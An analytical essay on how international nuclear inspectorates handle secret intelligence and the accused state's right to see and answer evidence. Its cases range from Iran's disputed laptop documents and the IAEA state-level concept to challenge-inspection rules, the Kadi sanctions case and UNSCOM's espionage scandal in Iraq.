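Pakistan pardoned Khan in February 2004 and never let IAEA inspectors question him directly, although as the seller he was the most obvious person to ask about other buyers. The agency had to rely on other members of the network, documents and what Pakistan's government, which was protecting Khan, chose to pass on. These sources were enough to check most of what Libya had bought, but not to establish who else had received the same material. Some members of the network had weapon-related documents in electronic form, which are easy to copy, and the agency called this a matter of serious concern.

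In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom they killed that October. The new authorities found several hundred mustard-filled munitions that he had never declared. During the bombing, North Korea's government said the West had tricked Libya into disarming in order to attack it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, cited Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment as a mistake.

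The lesson they drew is debatable. NATO intervened because Gaddafi was attacking his own people, and nobody knows whether Libya could have built a bomb by 2011. But Bush had offered Libya a return to "the family of nations" if it disarmed, and within eight years American and British aircraft were bombing it. A government deciding whether to confess must now consider what might happen to it afterwards, and an inspectorate cannot protect it.

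## What an accused state may see and answer

A government accused of secret nuclear work can deny the accusation without seeing the evidence, but it can hardly prove that a document is forged without having it. The government that supplied the document may have good reasons not to let the accused see it. Handwritten notes in the margin of a letter can help show whether the letter is genuine, but they can also show whose copy it was, which could get an informant killed. A supplier that has to hand over such a letter may withhold intelligence from the inspectors next time.

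### What Iran saw

The longest argument over what an accused state may see and answer concerned the "alleged studies", laptop documents whose authenticity Iran disputed. In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed a work plan for settling the agency's remaining questions. Iran called the studies baseless. The agency promised to give Iran access to the documents, and Iran promised to review them and report its assessment once it had received them all. *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues* (Albright and Shire, 2007) urged the Board to ask both sides to clarify the plan.

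The IAEA showed Iran electronic versions of the documents but gave it no copies. Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page presentation on the three alleged projects. That September, the IAEA reported that Iran had accepted that some of the information was accurate but had said it needed copies to prove that the documents were forged.

The suppliers of the material restricted what the agency could share with Iran. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, told the Board in June that the agency had received much of the material only electronically and had no authority to give Iran copies. He accepted that papers that might help someone build a weapon could stay secret, but he thought that releasing others would clearly help, including those that supposedly linked the three projects. In September he publicly asked the suppliers to let the agency share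 the documents with Iran, and he asked again a year later (ElBaradei, 2009).

He also pressed the United States in private. In his memoirs, as quoted by the American progressive news site Common Dreams (2012), he recalls asking how he could "accuse a person without revealing the accusations against him". This slightly misstates the problem, since Iran knew the accusations but could not examine the evidence for them.

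One letter in the file had nothing to do with secret uranium work, but the copy given to the IAEA had handwritten notes mentioning people named elsewhere in the file. Iran found the original, which had no notes. *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (Common Dreams, 2009) reports that Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said he showed the original to an IAEA team in January 2008 and that the team accepted it as authentic. The agency confirmed in August 2009 that it had seen the original.

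The title of that article claims more than the letter can prove. A forger might have added the notes to a real letter, or an Iranian official might have written them on a photocopy while the original stayed in a file. A handwriting expert could perhaps have determined which happened, but would have needed at least a good copy of the annotated version, and preferably the annotated sheet itself.

The restrictions continued after ElBaradei's tenure. Butt complained in *Pretty in Pink* that the agency would not show even Iran the secret information behind its request to visit a building at Parchin. While negotiating a new plan in 2012, Iran and the agency could not agree on wording about the documents. According to Soltanieh, two agency officials, including Grossi, who is now the director general, put the wording in brackets at the end of the meeting, which left it unresolved.

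### Answering without the documents

The agency replied that Iran knew its own activities better than any foreign government did, and could explain them without knowing who had reported them. It asked Iran to state which parts of the documents were correct and which were invented. It also asked for the originals of letters and contracts that Iran agreed were real, interviews with people named in the file, and access to three civilian workshops.

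An accused state that admits an activity but disputes its purpose can support its account without seeing the intelligence against it. Iran said it had developed a type of fast, precise detonator for civil and conventional military uses. It could have supported this with test records, orders and testimony from the engineers who did the work, without any American document.

The reply works less well when the state denies that something happened. One document described experiments on detonating a hemisphere of explosive evenly, a technique useful for a nuclear bomb. Iran said it had done no such experiments. If that was true, it had no records to produce, and its best defense would have been to show that the document was false.

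The agency sometimes shared the substance of a tip. In 2008 it received information that a foreign expert might have helped with the explosives experiments, told Iran the details and asked for an explanation. It could do this without handing over the document or, presumably, naming the supplier.

Iran also had a reason for caution unrelated to forgery, since answering questions about the alleged missile changes might reveal secrets about its conventional missiles. ElBaradei said the agency did not want to pry into those secrets, and he offered to work out arrangements to protect them.

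But missing documents do not explain all of Iran's refusals. Iran could have let inspectors into a civilian workshop without seeing the laptop file. In May 2011 it said it would take the agency's questions only after the agency had declared the 2007 work plan fully implemented, according to an IAEA report published by the United Nations (2011). Copies alone would probably not have satisfied a government that also wanted the case closed first.

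### The demand for copies at the Board

The NAM supported Iran's request. At a Board meeting in June 2009, it again backed ElBaradei's call for copies and treated the suppliers' refusal as an obstacle to verification. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, which then led the Movement, directed most of their criticism at the suppliers. This account comes from a leaked American cable, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *IAEA/Iran* (2009), which calls the NAM a "mouthpiece" for Iran and criticizes it for not mentioning Iran's failure to cooperate.

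The same cable contains good evidence that solidarity was not the only reason for the demand. Argentina, which is not in the NAM, strongly criticised Iran but also said member states should find new ways to share the documents with it. Mexico was equally critical and raised the matter in passing. South Africa called on Iran to answer the agency's questions and on the suppliers to provide the documents. These governments evidently thought Iran should both cooperate more and be able to see the evidence.

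The NAM applied the principle to Syria too. According to Zawya's *NAM reiterates confidence in IAEA's application of NPT safeguards*, it asked states with relevant information, including Israel, to give that information to the IAEA and let the agency share it with Syria.

Western governments also complained about disclosure. At the June 2009 meeting, the European Union, Canada and Australia wanted the Secretariat to tell the Board more about its analysis of Iran's suspected weapons work. That September, ElBaradei angrily rejected claims that he was hiding information from the Board, calling them politically motivated.

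In a letter that the IAEA circulated in 2009, Iran protested that Secretariat staff had again shown the disputed documents to member states, at a technical briefing on 1 September, and had presented only one side. Whatever Iran's motives, this is a reasonable argument for a hearing. If staff show evidence to the governments that will judge a case, the accused state should be able to answer it in front of them.

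### What the treaties guarantee

The IAEA's rules give an accused state several chances to respond. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance before reporting that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The state can also ask the Board to consider a dispute about the agreement and join the discussion. It can take most disputes to arbitration, but not the Board's finding on diversion.

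The Additional Protocol has a more specific rule for questions about a state's declarations. The agency must let the state clarify an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion from it. It must also do so before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Neither text gives the state a right to see the intelligence behind a question or to know who supplied it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with accusations more openly. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accusing state must make the request in its own name, describe the suspected violation and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, passes the request to the accused state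 at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive there.

The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. The Council reviews the inspectors' report afterwards, and if it finds that the accuser abused its rights, it considers making the accuser pay some of the cost.

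The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which countries began signing in 1996, reverses the voting rule by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve an inspection. A member that suspects another of a secret nuclear test must submit its evidence with the request for an inspection, and the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. If it rejects the request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

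| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accuses | The supplier can stay anonymous | A named member state | A named member state |
| What the accused receives | A question and a chance to clarify | The request and the information in it | The request and the evidence in it |
| The vote | No vote before staff ask questions | 31 of 41 can stop an inspection | 30 of 51 must approve an inspection |
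| Penalty for abuse | None | Possible costs | Possible costs and loss of rights |
| How often used | Routinely | Apparently never | Never, as the treaty is not in force |

A rule that requires votes to stop an inspection favours the accuser much more than one that requires votes to approve it, because abstentions then help the inspection go ahead. Scaled to the IAEA's 35-member Board, the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would require 27 votes to stop an inspection, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rule would require 21 to approve one. If the Board had split over an inspection as it did over the November 2025 resolution on Iran, with 19 in favour and 3 against, the inspection would have gone ahead easily under the chemical weapons rule and failed under the test-ban rule.

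Neither procedure appears to have been used, which is a reason for caution about copying either. The test-ban treaty cannot come into force until 44 listed countries ratify it, and several have not, including the United States, China and Iran. Apparently no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical convention, although the United States has publicly accused several members of violating it.

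There are several plausible reasons for this. The accuser has to put its name to the request and reveal some of what it knows. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused looks innocent. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. In 1998 Congress gave the American president the power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, so the United States would be in a weak position to insist that other states accept inspections.

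Members have instead used the convention's milder procedure for asking questions, which identifies the accuser and sets a deadline but does not ensure a useful answer. In October 2021, 45 countries formally asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

### The test-ban dispute over satellites and spies

During the test-ban negotiations in Geneva, governments argued about which evidence an accuser could use. The United States wanted to rely on its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other remote collection) as well as the treaty's planned international network of monitoring stations. China, Pakistan, Iran and others objected. Few countries had their own equipment of this kind, so only a small group could base an inspection request on it, and other countries would find the evidence difficult to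 check. The objectors also feared that loose wording would allow the use of spies' reports.

Under the negotiators' compromise, an accuser can use the international network, national technical means or both, but it must have obtained its own technical information in a way consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law". A related clause adds respect for the sovereignty of states.

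The compromise clearly permits satellite images and seismic readings. It is less clear whether it permits intercepted messages, and nobody has had to rule on one. When they signed the treaty, China and Iran declared that they opposed using espionage and human intelligence. Iran also wanted national technical means to be phased out as the international network improved.

The voting rule was a compromise too. The United States and several allies wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. China wanted to require approval by two-thirds of the Council, or 34 votes. In August 1996 they settled on 30 votes, four more than a simple majority.

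The objectors' most useful gain was arguably the monitoring network. It has seismic, underwater, infrasound and radioactivity stations in many countries, and every treaty member is entitled to the data. A small country can ask its own scientists whether an underground tremor looks like an explosion. If an American official reported an explosion that the network had not detected, other governments would at least have reason to ask why.

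The IAEA cannot easily copy this for documents stolen from a weapons programme. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in several countries, but a secret document may exist in only two or three places, so a hearing about it would depend much more on what the supplier chose to show.

### Bringing a hearing to the IAEA

In 2015 Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both former agency officials, proposed a hearing of this kind for the IAEA. The accusing state would give its information to the director general, who would share it with the Board. The Board would hear both governments and then decide what to do, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. The blog Arms Control Law, which published the proposal at length, called it "eminently workable".

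Rauf and Kelley make the existing models sound more like trials than they are. The chemical weapons council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, which leaves little time to weigh a defence, and the test-ban council has only four days. Both councils decide whether inspectors should go. Under their proposal, the Board would also examine the evidence, which would take longer and require skills that most governors do not have.

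A hearing would probably have improved the record in Iran's case. The United States would have had to defend the laptop documents to other governments, and Iran could have produced the clean letter and asked where the notes came from. Board members would have learned early which claims rested on one document. Kelley's complaint about the drawing of the Parchin chamber could also have come up before the agency published its report, in time for the agency to change the wording.

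A hearing is less likely to have changed the outcome. In 2009 most Board members were already calling on Iran to answer the agency's questions, including some that wanted Iran to have the documents. The United States could have presented the same electronic images at a hearing and still refused to hand over the paper documents. Iran's insistence on closing the old work plan first would have remained a problem.

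A political bargain finally moved the case forward. The agency's December 2015 assessment used information that Iran provided under an agreement the two signed on 14 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*. Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear deal the same day, which gave Iran a strong reason to cooperate.

The Iran deal contained something close to a hearing. Before asking to visit an undeclared site, the agency had to give Iran the basis for its concerns and ask for clarification. If the two could not agree within 14 days of a request for access, a joint commission had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the seats. In a deal that lifted sanctions,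 Iran had therefore accepted a panel on which its accusers could outvote it.

Iran had suggested the chemical weapons model in 2013, in a statement to the Board quoted by a reader of Arms Control Law. It liked that a government would have to make an accusation officially and take responsibility for it. But under that model, inspectors could have arrived at Parchin within days unless three-quarters of the council objected. Iran may have wanted accusers to be named without having to accept inspections at such short notice.

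The time lost to a hearing depends on when it takes place. If the Board debates a site before inspectors visit it, the accused state can clean up the site during the debate. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards whom Butt quotes, pointed out that an innocent state can suffer too, because if the agency names a building long in advance and then finds nothing there, people will assume that the state removed the evidence. At Parchin in 2005, inspectors named the buildings they wanted to see only when they arrived.

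It would be safer to let inspectors visit first, then hold the hearing before the Board makes any finding. Rauf and Kelley's version seems to put the hearing before the visit, since the Board would hear both sides and then decide on "the way forward". The Additional Protocol already allows the agency to seek access before hearing the state's explanation when delay would ruin the visit. A later hearing would do less for a state that objects to the visit, but it would still protect the state from a formal accusation based on evidence it had no chance to answer.

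The loss of tips is harder to reduce. At present a government can quietly brief the agency and let inspectors find their own evidence. Under Rauf and Kelley's procedure, it would have to identify itself and share its information with 35 governments, some of them friendly to the accused. Suppliers facing the disclosure dilemma most want to avoid that audience. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who was sympathetic to the proposal, conceded that reconciling the protection of sources with due process might not be easy.

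### What Kadi could see

Courts have faced the same conflict over United Nations sanctions on suspected terrorists. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence, and in 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure as it applied to him because he had no proper chance to defend himself.

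The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his comments and kept him on its list. He sued again. In 2013 the court accepted that security might prevent the authorities from showing him everything, but it required the reasons to be specific enough for him to answer. If he disputed them, the authorities had to support at least one with evidence. Judges could examine secret material themselves and decide whether a summary would be fair. If the authorities would not show it even to the judges, the court had to decide without it. The court found that none of the reasons against Kadi met these conditions.

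The Security Council had meanwhile created an Ombudsperson, who independently reviews requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, some of it confidential, tells the person as much as possible about the case and passes their replies to the sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all fifteen committee members reject it or one of them refers it to the full Council. Kadi left the UN list this way in October 2012. Well over half the people and organisations whose cases the office has completed have come off the list.

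By these standards, Iran was better informed than Kadi had been. It had seen many of the documents on a screen, and the agency had set out the allegations publicly in a long annex in November 2011. But Iran had no equivalent of the judges or the Ombudsperson. No independent person could examine the full file and report whether the agency had described it fairly.

The Board could appoint a few reviewers with security clearance whom both suppliers and NAM members accepted. The reviewers could question the supplier about the accused state's objections and check whether documents from ten governments came from ten separate sources. The accused would receive a summary detailed enough to answer, then the reviewers' conclusion. This would reveal much less than a hearing before the Board. But agreeing on the reviewers would be difficult, and a state that distrusted the Secretariat might distrust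 them too.

The court's standard would be too demanding for a decision to inspect, because a visit to a warehouse does much less harm than freezing a man's assets, at least if inspectors keep what they see confidential. The standard fits better when the Board is about to find that a state has broken its agreement. Findings based on the agency's own samples would meet it easily, but the claim about the uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian would need more support from documents that the reviewers could examine. If the supplier refused to show the reviewers a document, the Board would have to leave it out of its finding, though inspectors could still use it to decide where to look.

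## The dispute of 2012-2014 over what information the IAEA may use

Until 2012, governments mostly argued about intelligence case by case. That year a group of IAEA members, with Russia the most vocal, began to challenge the state-level concept, the agency's general method of using information. Under this concept, the agency plans its inspections from everything it knows about a country as a whole.

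Two recent cases had made governments uneasy. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence, according to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, which draws on interviews with former officials and diplomats. Some governments had not known that the agency used such information, or disliked that it did. In November 2011 Amano published his annex on Iran, and Russia protested. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) reports that Russia was also unhappy with how the agency had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. The agency had been calling its approach "information-driven safeguards", and Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven".

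### How the state-level concept works

Under the older system, inspectors followed a checklist for each type of facility, so similar reactors got similar checks in every country with the same kind of agreement. Inspectors checked separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium monthly, spent reactor fuel every three months, and natural or low-enriched uranium once a year. The system left little room for favouritism, but it concentrated inspectors on declared sites, which is how they missed Iraq's secret programme.

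The IAEA described the newer method most fully in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Suppose a country has power reactors but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. A team of IAEA staff first gathers the country's declarations, inspection results, published material such as satellite images, and any tips from other governments.

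The team then works out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, which is called acquisition path analysis. The country might take spent fuel from a reactor and separate the plutonium in a secret plant, or it might build a secret enrichment plant and feed it undeclared uranium. For each path, the team decides what inspectors would need to detect, which signs matter most, and which measures could reveal them. For example, cameras and seals might show that fuel had gone missing, while swabs might reveal enrichment.

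The result is an internal document called a state-level approach, which the team turns into a plan for each year. The country does not see the document, but the agency consults the country about the checks it will have to host. At the end of the year the agency evaluates the results and draws a conclusion about the country.

The method can reduce inspections as well as increase them. Rockwood writes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that if the agency is satisfied that a country has no secret plant for separating plutonium, it might inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. Countries therefore had a practical reason to care how the agency assessed them.

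### Where bias could enter

The team doing path analysis has to judge which tips are credible, what a country could build and which path deserves most attention, though the agency says the analysis involves no judgement about the country's intentions. The team also considers six "state-specific factors". The agency calls these factors objective, but some governments disagreed.

| Factor | Main objection |
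|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the agency's conclusion about the state | Little dispute |
| Nuclear industry and related technical capabilities | Russia said "related" could cover almost anything |
| Quality of the state's own nuclear accounting | It might count against developing countries |
| Whether the agency can use certain measures there | Little dispute |
| The state's cooperation with the agency | It depends on the Secretariat's opinion |
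| The agency's experience in the state | It depends on the Secretariat's opinion |

The agency replied that it would judge cooperation by facts such as whether reports arrived on time, whether inspectors got visas and how the state responded to questions. Mayhew finds this convincing, because staff can measure much of it from dates. But accurate dates would not remove bias in choosing which countries to question.

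Suppose two countries each fail to resolve one question in ten, but foreign tips lead the agency to ask the first country 20 questions and the second 2. On average, the first will have 2 unresolved questions and the second 0.2. A simple count would make the first look ten times less cooperative, even though both answered equally well and the staff treated them identically. The agency could avoid this by comparing the share of questions each country resolved. The concern is realistic because the supplementary report lists the number of unresolved anomalies as an example of the agency's experience in a state.

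IAEA staff have the most discretion when they look for undeclared activities. At declared facilities, the agency expresses its targets as a probability of detecting missing material within a set time. For undeclared activities, it said only that it would describe the necessary effort "in more general terms". Tips are mostly about undeclared activities, so they have the most influence where no numerical target limits it.

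### The report that made matters worse

The agency had been developing these methods since the 1990s without serious opposition. But in a 2010 speech, the head of its safeguards department called for more use of them and, by Mayhew's account, made an established practice sound new. Governments then received an annual report with unfamiliar details about evaluation teams and state-specific factors. At the June 2012 Board meeting, several governments said they did not understand which countries the concept covered. Russia accused the Secretariat that year of making decisions "behind closed doors".

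In September 2012 the General Conference asked Amano to explain the state-level concept to the Board. He answered the following August with an 11-page IAEA report, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), usually known by its document number, GOV/2013/38. In it he asked the Board only to "take note".

Russia wanted member states to approve the concept formally. Part of the problem was that "taking note" of a report could be understood in different ways. Rockwood says that it neutrally acknowledges that the Board has received information, while Mayhew says that people at the agency usually take it to mean approval. A government could therefore let a report pass without believing it had agreed to anything, and later find the Secretariat treating the matter as settled.

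Both writers call the reaction to the report vitriolic. People who attended the Board meeting told Mayhew that senior officials contradicted one another about whether the concept differed from "integrated safeguards", an earlier scheme for countries where the agency had found no cause for concern. Some governments feared the agency would use the concept to get Additional Protocol access in countries that had not accepted the Protocol. Others thought the Secretariat had consulted only certain members.

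The Board took note of the report and of Amano's promise to write a fuller one. At the next General Conference, many states objected to mentioning the concept in the annual safeguards resolution, according to Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post that welcomed their objections.

The Secretariat then invited written comments and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. Amano issued the supplementary report, which was more than 60 pages long, that August. Even some of the loudest critics received it well.

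### What the agency promised about tips

The supplementary report said the concept gave the agency no new rights and would not change the kinds of information it used. It said the agency would always approach the country concerned first, would not act on any information without analyzing it thoroughly, and would keep the Board informed about its use of tips. The report acknowledged that some tips had turned out not to be credible.

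It also said that third-party information was "a very small part" of what it had. This is surely true by volume, since countries' accounting reports contain around 700,000 entries a year. But volume is a poor measure of influence. In the North Korean case, a few American satellite images mattered more than thousands of routine entries could have.

The agency did not promise to name the governments that supplied tips or to let outsiders check how it assessed those tips. Several layers of reviewers examine each country evaluation, but all of them work for the safeguards department.

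### Russia's demand to name the source

Russia's governor on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, took up this gap at an agency symposium in October 2014. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014), he welcomed many of the new assurances and accepted that the agency could use all relevant information, but said this was not "a blank check". He said the Secretariat should disclose the origin of any information it had not obtained through its own inspections, and defend its credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He added that it should consider third-party information only if it had arrived officially and openly. Arms Control Law published the speech with enthusiastic approval in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014).

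Berdennikov had a good reason for the demand, because false accusations can contribute to wars and the Secretariat was asking governments to trust its choice of evidence. But his rule would probably stop most secret tips. It covered the planning of inspections as well as their conclusions, so a government would have to identify itself before inspectors could use its tip even to choose a building to visit. The rule also would not stop governments from choosing which information to supply.

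He later co-wrote a milder proposal with Thomas Countryman, a former senior American official, and two other specialists. Their paper appeared in NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), which came out of talks between Russian and American experts. They recommended that the Secretariat thoroughly describe to the Board the information behind its conclusions and be ready to defend it there. They did not ask it to name every source or refuse secret tips. Inspectors could follow a confidential lead, and the Secretariat would justify its conclusions afterwards. The four wrote as individuals, but their paper suggests that Russia and the United States might compromise on this point.

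### How the Non-Aligned position differed

Iran presented the dispute as one between the West and developing countries. In late 2012 its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" so that they could enter the national security domain of "mainly developing countries". Iran had taken over the NAM chair that August. Hibbs describes Iran as speaking on the "self-proclaimed behalf" of more than a hundred non-aligned countries, so Soltanieh's words are weak evidence of what other NAM members thought.

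The NAM's joint positions on individual cases differed from Russia's. The Movement had called for third-party information on Israel and Syria, so it evidently accepted that the agency could use such information. The NAM objected mainly that the accused state could not see the evidence. Berdennikov wanted the Secretariat to answer to the Board, where Russia in practice always has a seat. An accused developing country often has no seat, so disclosure to the Board alone might not help it much.

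Russia and the developing countries also had different interests. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the concept would barely affect inspections on its territory. Most developing countries do have such agreements. Some worried that the agency would mark them down for weak nuclear accounting, and one feared losing a favourable conclusion for that reason. Mayhew says this fear was mistaken, because the quality of a country's accounting affects how much checking it needs and is not a test it must pass. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) notes that the NAM had also long worried that inspections might crowd out the agency's work on nuclear development.

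### Old powers, poorly explained

Rockwood, who had been the agency's senior safeguards lawyer until late 2013, thought the critics were reopening a question that member states had settled twenty years earlier. Some critics argued that, without an Additional Protocol, the agency could verify only the material a country had declared. She replied that the standard safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, and that its drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what the state reported. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board had confirmed this broader interpretation in cases including South Africa, Romania and North Korea.

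The critics answered that those decisions concerned particular countries, and that some were only summaries by the Board's chair. Rockwood called this disingenuous. She wrote that comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board had used chair's summaries even for findings of non-compliance. Other critics conceded that the agency could follow up signs of secret work but said it could not go looking for them. Rockwood pointed out that inspectors are unlikely to find such signs without looking for them.

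She has the stronger legal argument about secret activities, but it does not address Berdennikov's demand about sources. He had accepted that the agency could use the information and was asking who should check it. The agency's Statute does not settle that question either. Under it, members should provide information that would be helpful "in the judgment of the member", which supports the agency's right to receive tips but also leaves each government free to decide which ones to send.

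Hibbs blamed the dispute more on poor communication than on any seizure of power. He thought the agency's specialists had spent a decade changing the system and inventing new labels for it without explaining the changes to member states. Much of the information was available in official reports, but Mayhew notes that these were long and technical, and that many missions in Vienna have few staff, who often rotate. Poorer countries were presumably the most likely to miss the information.

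Tariq Rauf, the former agency official, gave more weight to the intelligence itself. He told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that the approach became politicised as the agency began to rely on information from certain states, which insisted that it conceal their identity and not show the accused the information. This helps explain the distrust, but it cannot alone explain why the dispute broke out in 2012, because the agency had been using secret intelligence since the early 1990s. Rauf also mentions the worsening relations between Washington and Moscow, and notes that much of the push for the approach came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories. These two factors seem more likely to explain why Russia turned against methods it had once supported.

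### What changed in practice

Member states gained more say over how the agency conducts inspections. The General Conference's 2014 resolution, adopted by consensus, called for close consultation with each state on its state-level approach and required the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures on its territory. The 2013 and 2014 resolutions stressed that safeguards should not discriminate, that voluntary measures differed from obligations, and that the state-level concept created no new duties.

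The agency stopped using the term "information-driven" after 2011 but kept the method. NTI reports that by 2016 the agency had updated its approaches for the 53 countries that already had them. In 2017 it wrote approaches for 62 more, including 28 that had no Additional Protocol. By the end of 2019 it had approaches for 131 countries, which held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements. That year it also began a project to make its assessments of countries' capabilities more consistent and to define its performance targets better.

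The rules on secret information given to the IAEA hardly changed, and the agency still did not name Israel as its source when it followed up on the Tehran archive.

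## Information that flows back to governments: Iraq in the 1990s and Iran in 2025-26

Accused states worry about the information that leaves an inspectorate as well as the tips that enter it. North Korea said in 1993 that opening its military bases to inspectors would help American spies. A few years later the United States did use UN inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. Iran now makes a similar accusation against the IAEA, with much weaker evidence, but its fear that new inspections would help the United States and Israel choose bombing targets is harder to dismiss.

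### UNSCOM and the hidden antennas

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

UNSCOM began with almost no staff or money. Governments lent it experts and kept paying them, so many inspectors expected to return to defence ministries or intelligence services at home. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane and its pilots, and American analysts saw the photographs. In effect, governments traded tips and equipment for a good deal of information about Iraq.

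UNSCOM got results by trading information with governments. It supervised the destruction of hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent, and tips from several governments, including Israel's, helped it expose a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years.

Iraq kept moving documents and equipment before the inspectors arrived. In 1996 UNSCOM began intercepting the communications of the security units it suspected of organising this. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors trace files might also help American planners locate his bodyguards. UNSCOM could not decode and translate everything itself, so it relied on friendly governments for help. In 1998 the United States took over the interception. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine who had led many of UNSCOM's inspections, complained that the commission then received little of what the Americans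 heard.

The Washington Post and the Boston Globe exposed the eavesdropping in January 1999. In March the Post reported another operation, which the Americans had apparently hidden from UNSCOM. UNSCOM watched some Iraqi factories with remote cameras, and American technicians had concealed antennas in the equipment that relayed the pictures. For about three years, the antennas picked up Iraqi military communications.

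American officials said they had helped UNSCOM at its request, which was true of the operation UNSCOM knew about. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting any government use the commission to spy. He may well have been sincere, but he could not vouch for equipment when nobody had told him its real purpose.

It is less certain that inspections helped to choose targets. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, just after Butler reported that it was not cooperating. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the Post the following month that the target list, which included buildings used by Saddam's security units, drew heavily on what UNSCOM had learned. That seems likely, but the United States also had satellites and other sources, so outsiders cannot trace a particular bomb to a particular inspection.

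Iraq began obstructing inspectors in 1991, years before the eavesdropping, so espionage does not explain the obstruction, but it did give Iraq a true accusation to make. UNSCOM never returned after the bombing, and its successor had to wait almost four years to start work in Iraq.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council set up that successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999. Malaysia, a NAM member, abstained, as did China, France and Russia. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean crisis, became chairman.

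UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN staff, paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue and barred them from taking instructions from governments. It still accepted tips from governments, which went to Blix and a very small number of staff. He insisted that information flowed only one way. A government that sent a tip got no private report on what the inspectors found and had to wait for Blix's reports to the Security Council.

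The inspectors worked in Iraq from late November 2002 until just before the American invasion in March 2003. They carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. When Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council satellite images that he said showed Iraq clearing a chemical weapons site, Blix replied publicly that the movements could have been routine. Blix later said that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

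The reform therefore achieved its own aims fairly well. Nobody has produced evidence against UNMOVIC comparable to the hidden antennas, and the commission did not report what its most powerful member wanted.

Despite the staffing rule, Saddam said in January 2003 that the new inspectors were doing intelligence work too. Information could also reach the United States in ways the rule did not cover. American U-2s flew for UNMOVIC from February 2003, and the United States almost certainly saw the pictures they took. Blix told the Guardian in 2004 that he suspected the Americans of bugging his office and home. If they did, they could have learned what his inspectors knew without any inspector breaking a rule.

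The one-way rule may also have discouraged governments from sharing intelligence, since they got nothing back. Blix complained in December 2002 that Washington and London were not giving him enough. It later turned out that they had little accurate intelligence to give, so his complaint is weak evidence that the rule discouraged sharing.

### How inspections in Iran stopped

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to a Reuters dispatch carried by Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

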